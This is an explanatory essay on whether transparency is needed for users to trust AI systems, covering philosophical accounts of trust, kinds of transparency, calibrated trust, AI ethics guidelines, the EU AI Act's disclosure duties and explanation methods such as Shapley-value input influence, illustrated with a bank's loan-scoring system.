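# Is transparency needed for users to trust AI systems?

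## What trust and transparency mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems score loan applications, suggest diagnoses and answer questions for people who mostly cannot see how they produce their outputs. Ethics guidelines, legislators and companies that sell AI often say that people will trust these systems only if the systems are transparent. Researchers repeat the idea. In *Who to Trust, How and Why*, Duenser and Douglas (2023) reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust in connection with AI ethics principles, and 108 of them discussed it under transparency and explainability. Many simply assumed that transparency would build trust.

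Philosophers disagree about whether users need transparency to trust AI systems. Some hold that nobody can properly trust a system without some insight into how it works, others that a good test record is enough, and a third group thinks that users' trust is the wrong goal. The disagreement is partly real, but it also arises partly because "trust" and "transparency" each have several meanings.

An example helps to keep them apart. A bank uses a machine-learning system, meaning one that derived its rules from records of past loans. The system uses an applicant's income, debts, postcode and repayment history to recommend granting or refusing the loan. A loan officer reads the recommendation and can follow or overrule it. The applicant never sees the system but is affected by the decision.

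### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Most philosophers think of trust as reliance plus some "extra factor". To rely on something is to depend on it to perform as expected, as people do with chairs, buses and the weather. Philosophers usually look for the extra factor in how people react when things go wrong. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, compare a lamp that fails to light with a friend who reveals a sworn secret. The lamp's owner may be disappointed, but it would be odd to demand an apology from the lamp, whereas the friend has betrayed someone and owes them an apology.

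The test goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier's 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust*. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, Baier observes, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down, because they had only relied on him. Baier wrote that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down", but most later writers forget the milder half, according to *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*. Reliance can also outlast trust. If someone has poisoned food in the only local shop, people may have to keep buying there, relying on new security guards to frighten off the poisoner. A loan officer whose employer insists on the scoring system may likewise have to rely on it without trusting it.

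It is harder to say what the extra factor is. Baier thought that to trust people is to depend on their goodwill towards oneself. This seems too narrow, because patients trust doctors for their professionalism without supposing that the doctors are fond of them. It also includes cases that are not trust, since a confidence trickster depends on the victim's goodwill but does not trust the victim. The philosopher Karen Jones tried to repair the account by adding that the trusted person should be moved by the thought that someone is counting on her.

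Katherine Hawley defines trust without reference to motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes her view that to trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet that commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* recounts her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch to work. Someone who lives off the leftovers relies on the colleague, but has no complaint if one day there are none. If the two have been planning shared lunches, the colleague has a commitment to bring food, and going hungry starts to feel like a betrayal.

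Hawley's account also explains why some things are not matters of trust at all. Hawley (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, imagines trusting a colleague to remind her of a meeting and then being cross when no reminder comes. The fault is Hawley's, because the colleague never took on the job. A loan officer makes much the same mistake by expecting the scoring system to spot forged payslips when nobody designed it to.

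This view also has counterexamples. The philosopher Andrew Kirton describes an enlisted sailor struggling in the water after his ship sank. The navy's rescuers had a duty to pick up the officers first, but the officers were relatively safe in lifeboats, so the sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore that duty. They did their duty, and he felt betrayed because he had trusted them to break a commitment. Some philosophers conclude from cases like this that there are several kinds of trust, though most are still looking for a single account.

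A bank or a software company might have goodwill, responsiveness and commitment, but a scoring system seems not to. Jones wrote that people can rely on machinery but can trust only "agents, natural or artificial", and whether any AI system is such an agent is itself disputed. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that this discussion has overlooked a form of trust that people have towards objects. Climbers trust a rope when they stop questioning whether it will hold. Someone crossing a field full of gopher holes has to rely on the ground, but does not trust it if they test it before each step. In Nguyen's sense, an officer who reworks every score by hand does not trust the system, even if she ends up following it.

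A workable definition of trust in AI, then, is a user's attitude of depending on a system, or on its makers, without checking each time, while exposed to harm if they fail. Many philosophers would add an expectation of goodwill or commitment. This trust is also usually limited to a particular task. An officer can sensibly trust the system on ordinary salaried applicants without trusting it on farmers with irregular incomes.

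Trustworthiness, unlike trust, consists of the properties of a system or its makers that make trust in them deserved, whether or not anyone trusts them. Durán and Pozzi show that people can trust someone who is untrustworthy and distrust someone who is trustworthy. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification, and her patients very likely trusted her. Conversely, people refuse to believe honest speakers because of their race or gender, or come to distrust individual immigrants after hearing a politician abuse immigrants as a group. Engineers can build a safe and reliable AI system, but they cannot program people to trust it, as Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, because people form their impressions from whatever cues they happen to notice.

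Alemi's patients may have had decent grounds for trusting her, since she was practising as a psychiatrist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust justified when it rests on good evidence and well-grounded when it is directed at someone trustworthy, so their trust could have been justified without being well-grounded. In most of the argument about AI, warranted trust means trust for which the user has good evidence, which makes mistakes less likely but cannot rule them out.

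### What people call transparency

In the broadest sense, transparency means making information about a system available. The word also has a nearly opposite meaning. Andrada, Clowes and Smart note in *Varieties of Transparency* that philosophers of technology call a tool transparent when its user focuses on the task and stops noticing the tool. People who call for transparent AI generally want to be able to see into the system.

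Even so, they may want quite different information. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, begins with "outward" transparency, which concerns the system's relation to the people around it. An organisation can be open about its purposes and values. The bank, for example, could say who built the scoring system, why the bank bought it and who profits from it. Another form is AI disclosure, which means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system or with content made with AI. Walmsley mentions the airline Aer Lingus, whose chatbot answered customers' first messages on Twitter and disclosed what it was only if somebody asked. A company can also state how well its system performs and where it fails, for instance that its recommendations are right four times in five, and less often for the self-employed. These forms of transparency mainly require honesty,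 so they are relatively easy to achieve.

The inner workings are more difficult. Walmsley distinguishes explaining one particular output from explaining how the system works in general. The refused applicant might ask, "Why did I get this score?" or how much postcodes count compared with income. With a simple system, the general explanation and her file are enough to explain her score. But explaining her score doesn't explain the system in general, since the bank might be able to say that her three missed payments led to the refusal without a complete account of how the system treats everyone else.

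Durán and Pozzi describe a real case in which a single output was explained using Datta, Sen and Zick's method for measuring how much each input influences a system's output. A system had classified "Mr X", a 23-year-old man from Vietnam, as having a low income despite $14,000 in capital gains. The result looked suspicious because only 2.1 per cent of people with gains above $10,000 fall into that class. According to the report on his case, the classification was due mainly to his marital status, relationship and education, and not to his country of origin. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, and an explanation can sound plausible without being faithful. Some methods fit a simple model to the system's behaviour around a single case, without examining its internal workings.

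In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three forms of insight into the mechanism itself. She sets secrecy aside and considers only the obstacles that face skilled people who already have full access.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm a system follows, meaning the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. If the bank used a scorecard that added points for income and subtracted points for debts, its staff would know these rules. If it uses a large neural network, they probably do not. The engineers know the procedure that trained the network and could, with enough patience, trace every number through it, but they still could not say what general rule it applies to applicants.

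Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. The bank's programmers may know that the system is meant to average 24 months of repayments, but not that a function they borrowed treats a blank month as a missed payment. Errors like this can go unnoticed for years, even in good software. Creel reports that cosmologists found coding errors in standard packages only when they ran the same calculation in two of them and compared the results.

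Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with the actual hardware and data. It could reveal that the credit agency merged the applicant's file with a namesake's, or that the bank chased late payers harder in some districts, making those districts look worse in its records than they are. Creel's own example is the risk scores that some American courts use in sentencing, which often draw on a person's number of prior arrests. If members of one racial group are more likely to be arrested for the same crime, the data bring that bias into sentencing, and nobody could discover it by reading the algorithm or the code.

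Creel argues that each of the three kinds of transparency can exist without the others. For example, the bank could publish its full algorithm without helping the applicant with the muddled file. Andrada and colleagues observe that users and regulators may also need different information, even when both want to know whether a system is trustworthy.

### Three claims in one question

When people say that trust in AI needs transparency, they may have any of these claims in mind:

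- Transparency causes trust. People who receive information about a system come to trust it, and people who receive none do not.
- Warranted trust requires transparency. Without it users may well trust the system, but they lack good grounds for doing so.
- Developers and deployers owe people transparency, whether or not anybody trusts the system as a result.

Experiments can test the claim about causes. The claim about warrant belongs to the theory of knowledge, and the claim about what people are due belongs to ethics and law. Each claim can be true while the other two are false, though the three are easy to confuse. To illustrate, suppose transparency means that the bank gives a short explanation with every recommendation.

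Suppose loan officers have watched the system for years and seen that its recommendations are nearly always right. The bank uses it only to decide which files the officers open first, and they read every file in full the same day. The bank then adds explanations, which the officers like, and they begin to rely on the system more. The explanations increased the officers' trust, although they already had good reason to trust the system and applicants had little claim to an explanation.

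Now suppose the bank launches an entirely new kind of 30-year loan and uses the system only to forecast the bank's losses. With no past results to check, the analysts could have good grounds for trusting the forecast only if they saw what was driving it. They get the explanations, find them tedious, and trust the forecast as much as before. In this case, warranted trust required transparency, but transparency did not increase the analysts' trust, and no applicant stood to gain or lose.

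Finally, the bank refuses the applicant whose file contains someone else's unpaid debt. It seems clear that the bank owes her its reason, so that she can get the file corrected. That would be true even if the system had an excellent track record and the officers were fully entitled to trust it without explanations. Once she reads the explanation, she will reasonably trust the system less.

Walmsley points out that people can challenge a decision without knowing how a system reached it. The applicant could show that she has always paid her debts and ask a person to look again. So a right to challenge decisions does not by itself establish a right to explanations. The claim about warrant also depends heavily on what transparency means. If published test results count as transparency, the claim is close to trivial, because good grounds nearly always consist of some sort of information. If transparency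 means explanations or insight into the mechanism, the claim is a serious one that philosophers dispute.

### Calibrated trust

More trust is not always better. Duenser and Douglas call it overtrust when users think a system is more capable than it is, and distrust when they underestimate it. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability, so that users accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. Any single recommendation can be right or wrong, and the user can accept or reject it, which gives four possible outcomes.

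| | Officer accepts the recommendation | Officer rejects the recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System is right | Good decision | Underreliance: a right output goes to waste |
| System is wrong | Overreliance: the error gets through | Good decision: the officer catches the error |

The number of good decisions is the number of right outputs the officer accepts plus the number of wrong ones she rejects. Suppose the system makes 100 recommendations and 80 are right. An officer who accepts them all makes 80 good decisions. A second officer has heard that the system is right 80 per cent of the time, so she overrules 20 recommendations at random. On average, she rejects 16 right ones and 4 wrong ones, so she makes 64 + 4 = 68 good decisions, fewer than if she had accepted them all. A third officer also overrules 20, but she can tell to some extent which ones are doubtful, and 15 of the 20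 are wrong. She makes 75 + 15 = 90 good decisions.

The second and third officers accept the same number of recommendations, so a researcher who measured only how often they accepted them would conclude that they trusted the system equally. Calibration therefore has to hold case by case, and a design that raises acceptance of all recommendations may leave calibration unchanged or make it worse.

Calibrated trust is worth distinguishing from warranted trust, although Duenser and Douglas treat the two terms as synonyms. An officer who accepts every output because the screen looks professional has no good grounds for trust, but that trust may be well calibrated if the system happens to be nearly perfect. If an officer instead trusts a system because of a convincing but falsified test report, the trust is badly calibrated even though the officer has good grounds for it.

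The table also records what people do, while trust is an attitude, and the two do not always match. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their minds about equally in response to advice from either. Loans pose an extra difficulty because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so for a large share of recommendations the officer never learns which row of the table the applicant was in.

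## How ethics guidelines and laws connect trust to transparency

After 2016, companies, governments and professional bodies began publishing many sets of ethical principles for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 of these documents and grouped their contents under eleven principles. Private companies wrote 19 of them and government agencies wrote 18. More than a third of the documents came from the United States or the United Kingdom, and none came from an African or South American country acting alone.

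Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, more than any other principle. Justice and fairness followed with 68, and trust came eighth with 28. The gap is partly due to the researchers counting a document under transparency if it raised any of eight ideas, including explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure, but under trust only if it named trust itself. Still, at least 45 documents must have called for transparency without treating trust as a principle.

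These documents also give different reasons for wanting transparency. According to Jobin and colleagues, they mainly present it as a way to reduce harm and improve AI. Some give legal reasons, and a few connect it with democratic participation. Jobin and colleagues cite about a dozen documents that present transparency as a way to foster trust, roughly one in six of those that call for transparency. So the idea that people will trust AI if it is transparent is common in the guidelines, but only a minority give it as a reason for wanting transparency.

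There was little agreement on what to disclose. Suggestions included source code, how data is used, the system's limitations, the laws that apply to it and the money invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main supporters of audits, while companies tended to suggest technical solutions.

The 28 documents on trust varied just as much. Some called for trustworthy technology, others for trustworthy developers, and several stressed the trust of customers. A few required AI to be transparent, understandable or explainable so that people would trust it. One instead proposed making sure that AI meets public expectations, without demanding that people understand it. Another warned against excessive trust. Several, especially from companies, proposed fostering trust through education, while a smaller number argued that trust may lead people to scrutinise AI less. Jobin and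 colleagues consider it an open question whether fostering public trust in AI is morally desirable.

### Three official definitions

The phrase "trustworthy AI" spread largely through the work of an expert group that the European Commission appointed in 2018. In the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group defined trustworthy AI as AI that is lawful, ethical, and robust both technically and in its social surroundings. Transparency is one of seven requirements that the group said such a system should meet, alongside human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability.

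The group's idea of transparency has three parts:

- Traceability means keeping records from which somebody can later reconstruct how a system reached its decision. The bank with the loan-scoring system would record which data and which version of the software produced each score.
- Explainability means that people can get an explanation of the system and its decisions in a form that suits them. A refused applicant needs a few plain sentences, and an auditor needs much more.
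- Communication means AI disclosure, together with telling people what the system can and cannot do.

Under this definition, a system that fails the transparency requirement is not trustworthy AI, however well it performs. The group therefore did not need to show that people trust transparent systems more, or that nobody can have good grounds for trusting an opaque one. Someone who thinks a good test record is enough will reject the definition, so the guidelines cannot settle whether it is enough.

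The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). OECD ministers last revised it in May 2024, partly to clarify what information people should receive. Under the current text, organisations and individuals who deploy or operate AI should provide "meaningful information". People should gain a general understanding of AI systems, including their capabilities and limitations, and know when they are interacting with one, including at work. Where it is "feasible and useful", they should also get a plain account of the data, factors or logic behind an output. Anyone harmed by an output should have the information they need to challenge it.

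Trust is not among these four purposes. *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, the OECD's explanation of the principle, likewise concerns knowing when one is engaging with AI and being able to challenge the outcome. In the preamble, the OECD calls trust "a key enabler of digital transformation" and treats the trustworthiness of AI systems as a key factor in their adoption. It also hopes that companies will compete on trustworthiness. The OECD therefore justifies transparency mostly by what people can do with the information, and treats trust as part of its case for economic growth.

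In November 2021, the General Conference of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It contains all three claims that people run together when they say that trust needs transparency. The first is about causes, since transparency is supposed to give people appropriate information to "enable their understanding and foster trust". The second is close to a claim about whether trust is warranted, since people "should have good reason to trust" that AI can bring benefits. The third is about what people are due. They should know when an algorithm has informed a decision about them, be able to get the reasons if the decision affects their rights, and be able to put their case to a member of staff who can correct it.

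UNESCO's demanding definition of explainability covers the outcome, the input and output, and how each "algorithmic building block" works and contributes to the outcome. Creel's account of large neural networks suggests that engineers often cannot explain them in this much detail. UNESCO softens the standard by saying that outcomes should "aim to be" understandable, as appropriate to the context. It is stricter about serious threats to human rights and says that transparency may then require developers to share their code or data.

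Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3* compares how governments have put the OECD's transparency principle into practice. Governments tend to worry that AI increasingly imitates human interaction and that people cannot see the factors behind its decisions, but they have chosen different requirements to address these concerns.

### What the guidelines leave out about trust

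In *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, the philosopher Karoline Reinhardt (2022) examined what trust means in AI ethics guidelines. She combined the collections from five earlier surveys, including that of Jobin and colleagues, and added some documents that the surveys had missed. After removing duplicates, she had roughly 100 documents.

Nearly all the documents that mention trust present it as something good that should be increased. The verbs Reinhardt found used with trust include "build", "cultivate", "earn", "elevate", "foster", "inspire" and "reinforce". Only a few authors warned against blind or excessive trust, and they rarely mentioned that people can lose trust.

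Most of them also valued trust as a means to something else. In a typical example, the Australian government's ethics framework, the government expected AI to increase well-being and lift the economy, but thought this would happen only if citizens trusted AI applications. An organisation that wants trust for the sake of adoption may still give good advice, but it has a reason to be satisfied with trust that people have no good grounds for.

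The documents also differed on who should trust whom. The people expected to trust could be the general public, customers, citizens, employees or doctors, and they were expected to trust either the technology or its developers and designers. The Asilomar AI Principles, a 2017 statement by AI researchers and others, refer to trust among the researchers themselves. These differences affect what people would need to be told. A customer deciding whether to trust a company might want to know who profits from its system, while a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis would want to know how often the system is wrong.

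No single principle appeared in all the guidelines as a basis for trustworthy AI. Reinhardt cites about two dozen documents that connect transparency with trust or trustworthiness, about ten that do so for safety and security, and only three for reliability. Some authors probably had reliability in mind when they wrote about robustness or safety, but the imbalance is still odd, because an unreliable system seems a bad thing to trust however open its makers are. IBM's principles contained one of the plainest statements of the link with transparency: "we don't blindly trust those who can't explain their reasoning". Perhaps surprisingly, the guidelines rarely treated who had developed a system, or what data they had trained it on, as relevant to trust.

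Reinhardt's main complaint is that the guidelines overload the word "trustworthy". The qualities they attach to it include fairness, privacy, human rights, healthy ecosystems and, in one case, women's economic empowerment. She calls the result an intellectual "land of plenty", where every good thing is available at once. A concept can cover several requirements and still be useful. A safe car, for example, needs good brakes, good tyres and seat belts, but engineers know how to test brakes and can usually fit them without giving up the seat belts. Reinhardt's point is that developers have no comparable way to apply the whole list of qualities that supposedly make AI trustworthy.

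Some principles on the list also conflict, though the guidelines seldom address this. Reinhardt gives the example of transparency and privacy, and she thinks nobody can have both at the same time for the same entity. Suppose the refused loan applicant wants to see the records of past borrowers that led to her score. The more the bank shows her, the less privacy those borrowers have. Without guidance on which principle comes first, developers can pick the ones that suit them, and users cannot know which ones they picked. Reinhardt suggests shortening the list, ranking the principles or possibly giving up the idea of trustworthy AI, but does not choose between these options.

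She also argues that people need trust only when they are uncertain about an outcome that could harm them, and that most guidelines overlook both the uncertainty and the vulnerability. Transparency reduces uncertainty, so someone who had all the information about a system and understood it would know how it works and would not need to trust it. On this view, the guidelines recommend transparency to build trust, even though it makes trust less necessary.

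This conclusion is probably too strong for most real cases. Hardly anybody gets full information about an AI system, and a short explanation of a loan decision leaves plenty of uncertainty. Reinhardt also grants that someone who knew everything about a system would still have to trust the people who develop and run it. But her argument does show that the loan officer might use an explanation to check the recommendation, in which case she is trusting the system less, or might take its presence as a sign that she needn't check.

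Reinhardt also thinks the guidelines neglect the person who does the trusting. People have to grant trust and can withdraw it later, but the guidelines treat it as a product that companies could make by following the right steps. Reinhardt observes that people tend to trust a system more easily if it has a voice, although a voice is no evidence of trustworthiness. She argues that respecting people's autonomy means letting them decide whether to trust a system and not luring them into it, even when trusting would benefit them.

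Developers who make a system transparent to win users lose their reason for doing so if users stay away. Reinhardt would rather they had other reasons, such as binding standards and compulsory audits. She describes these as institutional forms of distrust, like the checks and balances in a democracy, and suspects that calls for trust sometimes take the place of strict law. Some critics go further and dismiss "trustworthy AI" as a marketing term.

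UNESCO's recommendation, which predates Reinhardt's article by some months, already addresses part of her criticism. UNESCO acknowledges that its principles can conflict, and names privacy, safety and security as possible reasons to limit transparency. It asks that each situation be assessed, within the limits of proportionality and human rights. But it does not rank the principles, so two careful companies could follow the recommendation and publish very different amounts of information. The OECD calls its principles complementary and wants readers to consider them as a whole. It asks for explanations only where they are "feasible and useful", which leaves developers a lot of discretion.

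UNESCO also focuses more on the person who trusts. It wants people to have good reasons for trust, and in its preamble it respects the wish of some people not to take part in every technological development. It presents the recommendation as a basis for accepting or rejecting AI technologies, so a refusal to trust need not be a problem to solve. The OECD's provision for people who want to challenge an output has a similar effect, although in its preamble the OECD still presents trust mainly as a way to help adoption.

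The other two criticisms still apply. UNESCO often mentions vulnerable people, but it means groups who need protection, such as children, older people and the ill, whereas Reinhardt means the vulnerability that anyone accepts by trusting. The overloading has, if anything, got worse, since UNESCO describes trustworthiness as the outcome of putting all ten of its principles into practice.

### What became law

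Unlike a recommendation, which countries and companies can ignore, the European Union's AI Act is binding. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the transparency duties in its Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. These duties apply to providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market under their own name, and to deployers, who use the systems for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out four duties.

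| Who has the duty | What they must do | Main exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Providers of systems that interact directly with people | Design the system so that people know they are interacting with AI | Cases where this is obvious; some law enforcement systems |
| Providers of systems that generate or manipulate images, video, audio or text | Mark the output in a machine-readable format that makes it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated | Help with standard editing; changes that are not substantial; some law enforcement systems |
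| Deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data | Tell the people exposed to the system that it is operating | Some law enforcement systems |
| Deployers who use AI to make deepfakes, or text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or manipulated the content | Text under human review or editorial control, if someone takes editorial responsibility; some law enforcement systems; a special regime for art, fiction and satire |

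The information must be clear, and people must receive it by their first interaction or exposure. *AI Act*, a commentary from the law firm DAC Beachcroft (Kowalski, 2026), gives examples from the guidelines. A video that uses AI to show someone resembling a politician giving a speech is a deepfake, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not, because nobody would think it was real. Chatbots and AI companions must make clear that they are AI. A human customer service agent who gets help from AI does not have to mention it.

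These duties amount to AI disclosure, which is a small part of what the expert group, the OECD and UNESCO meant by transparency. If the bank takes loan applications through a chatbot, the provider must ensure that applicants know it is a chatbot. None of the four duties requires anyone to tell an applicant why the bank refused her loan, or how often the scoring system is wrong.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, come closer to requiring that kind of transparency. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. That would help the loan officer, at least. The high-risk rules were also due to apply from August 2026, but in July EU legislators postponed them by passing *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law usually known as the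 AI Omnibus. As Kowalski explains, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

The Omnibus also gave some providers more time to mark their output. According to the law firm CMS, providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text had until 2 December 2026 if those systems were on the market before 2 August 2026. The marking duty now covers both old and new systems. The other duties in Article 50 had no grace period. Companies that break the transparency rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their turnover.

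Unlike the Act, the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the law authoritatively. The Commission approved the guidelines' content on 20 July 2026 but put off formal adoption until translations were ready (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). By November the translations were available on the Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), which describes the guidelines as adopted.

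Trust is among the official reasons for Article 50, though mostly not trust in AI systems. The Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs explaining its purposes, give deception as the main concern. *Recital 132*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies telling people that they are interacting with AI on the grounds that such systems may pose "specific risks of impersonation or deception". *Recital 133*, also reproduced by the firm, cites trust as a reason for marking synthetic content. People find it increasingly hard to distinguish this content from authentic content, and legislators feared for "the integrity and trust in the information ecosystem".

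That concern is about whether people can still believe photographs, recordings and news reports. A label on a deepfake is supposed to stop people from believing it, so that they can go on believing genuine recordings. The label would serve that purpose even if it made everyone more suspicious of AI. Experiments can test whether labels raise or lower trust.

The Act's general aims include the "uptake of trustworthy AI", which reflects the more familiar idea that people should trust AI so that they will use it. In explaining Article 50, the European Commission puts more weight on informed decisions, personal autonomy and human dignity. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, gives similar reasons in *Safer and more transparent AI*, which says the purpose is to help people make informed decisions and protect themselves from deception. These reasons suggest that companies owe people the information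 whatever its effect on trust. A provider whose chatbot identifies itself as a chatbot at the outset has met the duty, even if the customer then ends the conversation.

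## The case that trust requires transparency

The European Commission's expert group made transparency part of its definition of trustworthy AI, but some philosophers have tried to derive the requirement from the nature of trust itself. *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (von Eschenbach, 2021) is one such attempt, and it focuses mainly on deep learning, which uses large neural networks. These networks are called black boxes because people can observe the inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens in between.

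### From trust to transparency

Von Eschenbach's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can properly trust someone with a task only if they judge that person trustworthy.
2. To judge someone trustworthy, they need good reason to believe that the person is competent and will act on their behalf.
3. Acting on people's behalf means doing the task in a way, and for reasons, that fit their interests and values.
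4. People can have good reason to expect this only if they have some insight into how and why the person does the task.
5. So people can properly trust someone with a task only if they have some insight into how and why that person does it.

He applies the same standard to AI systems that affect important human interests. If nobody can tell how a deep-learning system reaches its outputs, people may have good reason to rely on it but not to trust it, however accurate it is.

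He uses the example of an investment broker to show why competence is not enough. The broker invests money for a client who is strongly committed to fighting climate change. If the broker earns a good return by knowingly investing it in coal power plants, the client can reasonably feel betrayed, even though the broker was competent and stole nothing.

Something similar could happen with a system that courts use to predict reoffending. Courts are supposed to treat people equally, so they need more than accurate predictions. Von Eschenbach cites the news organisation ProPublica's analysis of one such system, COMPAS. ProPublica found that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get higher risk scores, even after accounting for earlier crimes, later reoffending, age and gender. Other researchers have since questioned whether this shows racial bias.

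Von Eschenbach thinks users need an explanation of the particular output, not of everything the system does. Similarly, patients deciding whether to trust a doctor want to know why the doctor recommends this treatment and whether the reason takes account of their interests. They don't need years of medical training, and a complete description of the doctor's brain would not help them decide.

The most doubtful step is the claim that good reasons require insight. The client could learn from years of statements that the broker never buys coal, without knowing the broker's motives. Von Eschenbach seems to allow for this, since he says it can be enough to know how someone typically does a task. For an AI system, the equivalent might be a record of how it treats different groups of people, which testers can collect without looking inside the system. ProPublica found the differences in COMPAS scores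 in much this way, by comparing the scores with what defendants later did.

A defender of the argument can reply that testers find only what they look for. A bank would probably test whether its loan-scoring system treats men and women differently, but it might never think to test whether the system lowers people's scores for paying a divorce lawyer. Without that test, an applicant who would object to this has no assurance that it isn't happening, but an explanation of her score might reveal it.

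*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that it makes sense to give a decision-maker's reasons only if the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. Black-box models do not, so the tools that explain them can at best identify causes. If that is right, nobody can ask a scoring system why it penalised divorce the way a client can ask a broker why he bought coal. But the case for transparency probably doesn't need reasons of this kind. The applicant needs to know that the payment lowered her score, whether or not the system had a motive. If she wants a motive, she can ask the bank why it let the system use such information.

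### Trusting the people around the system

Von Eschenbach doubts that explanation tools can do enough for ordinary users, so he turns to people like the bank's staff. One common tool, the heat map, marks the parts of an image that contributed most to an output, but it helps only if those parts look like something people recognise. Other tools replace the system with a simpler model, which may be too simple to be accurate or still too complicated for anyone without training. Most users will therefore have to ask an expert, and von Eschenbach points out that they are then trusting the expert.

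Von Eschenbach concludes that people should ask whether they can trust the whole "socio-technical system", meaning the technology together with the people and organisations around it. His example is a deep-learning system for diagnosing cancer. The patient trusts the doctor because she seems competent and seems to be acting on his behalf. The doctor trusts a technician, who can understand the explanations the tools produce. The deep-learning system may remain a black box to the patient, but he can still have good reason to trust the arrangement as a whole. Von Eschenbach also uses this argument to answer the complaint that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people.

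This position is considerably weaker than the claim that people must have insight into whatever they trust. It requires the patient to have insight into his doctor's reasons, and somebody further along the chain to have insight into the machine. That seems much closer to how people trust medicine in general, since few patients know how a scanner works.

The chain still has to end with someone who understands the system. That requirement is in tension with the first half of the article, where von Eschenbach says that deep learning "may never be transparent to anyone, not even to the expert". One of his examples is Deep Patient, a neural network that researchers trained on 12 years of records from 700,000 patients. It predicted diseases such as diabetes, schizophrenia and cancer better than simpler algorithms did, but the researchers could not tell how. With a system like that, the doctor would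 trust the technician, and the technician could rely only on the system's results.

The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen reaches a harsher conclusion about science, that when scientists use opaque AI "there can be no rationally grounded relationships of trust" (quoted in Peters 2024, *Living with Uncertainty*). In her view, the AI is not suitable to trust, and scientists cannot take proper responsibility for workings they cannot see. If she is right, trusting the people who use the AI instead of the AI itself does not help. Peters agrees that science depends on trust between people but denies that opaque AI destroys it. Whether it does depends largely on what responsibility involves. A hospital could promise to compensate patients for a system's mistakes without understanding the system, but this is different from vouching that a particular diagnosis is right.

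Von Eschenbach also assumes that everyone in the chain, including health insurers and hospital administrators, shares the goal of treating disease efficiently and effectively. But insurers and administrators may care more about efficiency than the patient does, so the patient might also want to know who chose the system and what they hoped to gain from it. This is the "outward" transparency Walmsley describes, which requires no insight into the neural network.

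### Reasons to believe a single output

Another argument for transparency is that people who understand how a system reached an output have evidence for believing it. Durán and Pozzi describe this argument, which does not involve goodwill or values. Suppose a system predicts that a patient has flu. An explanation tool called LIME can show that sneezing and a headache counted towards the prediction, while the absence of fatigue counted against it. A doctor can compare this with what she knows about flu.

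Seeing the reasons for an AI system's outputs can help a user spot individual errors, unlike a general success rate. If a loan officer sees that a low score was due mainly to a debt the applicant has already repaid, the officer has a reason to reject that score.

*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, by Datta, Sen and Zick, describes Mr X, a man whom a model classed as having a low income despite his large capital gains. His case shows how much an explanation can provide. Datta, Sen and Zick trained the model on US census data to demonstrate their method, and nobody used the model to make real decisions.

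To measure how much an input matters, Datta and colleagues replace it with a value drawn at random from the population and leave the other inputs alone. For one person, the input's influence is the probability that the replacement changes the output. If random marital statuses changed someone's classification in 30 draws out of 100, the influence of marital status would be 0.3. But sometimes two inputs each make no difference alone, because either one is enough to keep the output as it is. For Mr X, they therefore replaced inputs in different combinations and averaged how much each input added, which is called its Shapley value.

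The method can distinguish information a model uses from information that is only correlated with its outputs. Datta and colleagues trained some models with gender as an input and others without it. Several standard statistical measures showed about the same association between gender and the outputs in both cases, and sometimes a stronger one in the models without gender. The influence of gender, as measured by the method, was above zero in the models that had it as an input and exactly zero in those that did not.

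Three inputs did most to put Mr X in the low-income class: he had never married, he had left school after the 11th grade, and the census listed him as a child in someone else's household. Capital gains were at the opposite end of the chart, so the model had used them too. If the census had wrongly recorded him as single, he would now know which entry to correct.

He would not know why being single counted against him. The model may have learned that young single people who live with their parents tend to earn little, but he could not tell that from a list of influences. Marital status could also be a proxy for something else. Across the dataset, it contributed more than sex did to the gap between the model's classifications of men and women.

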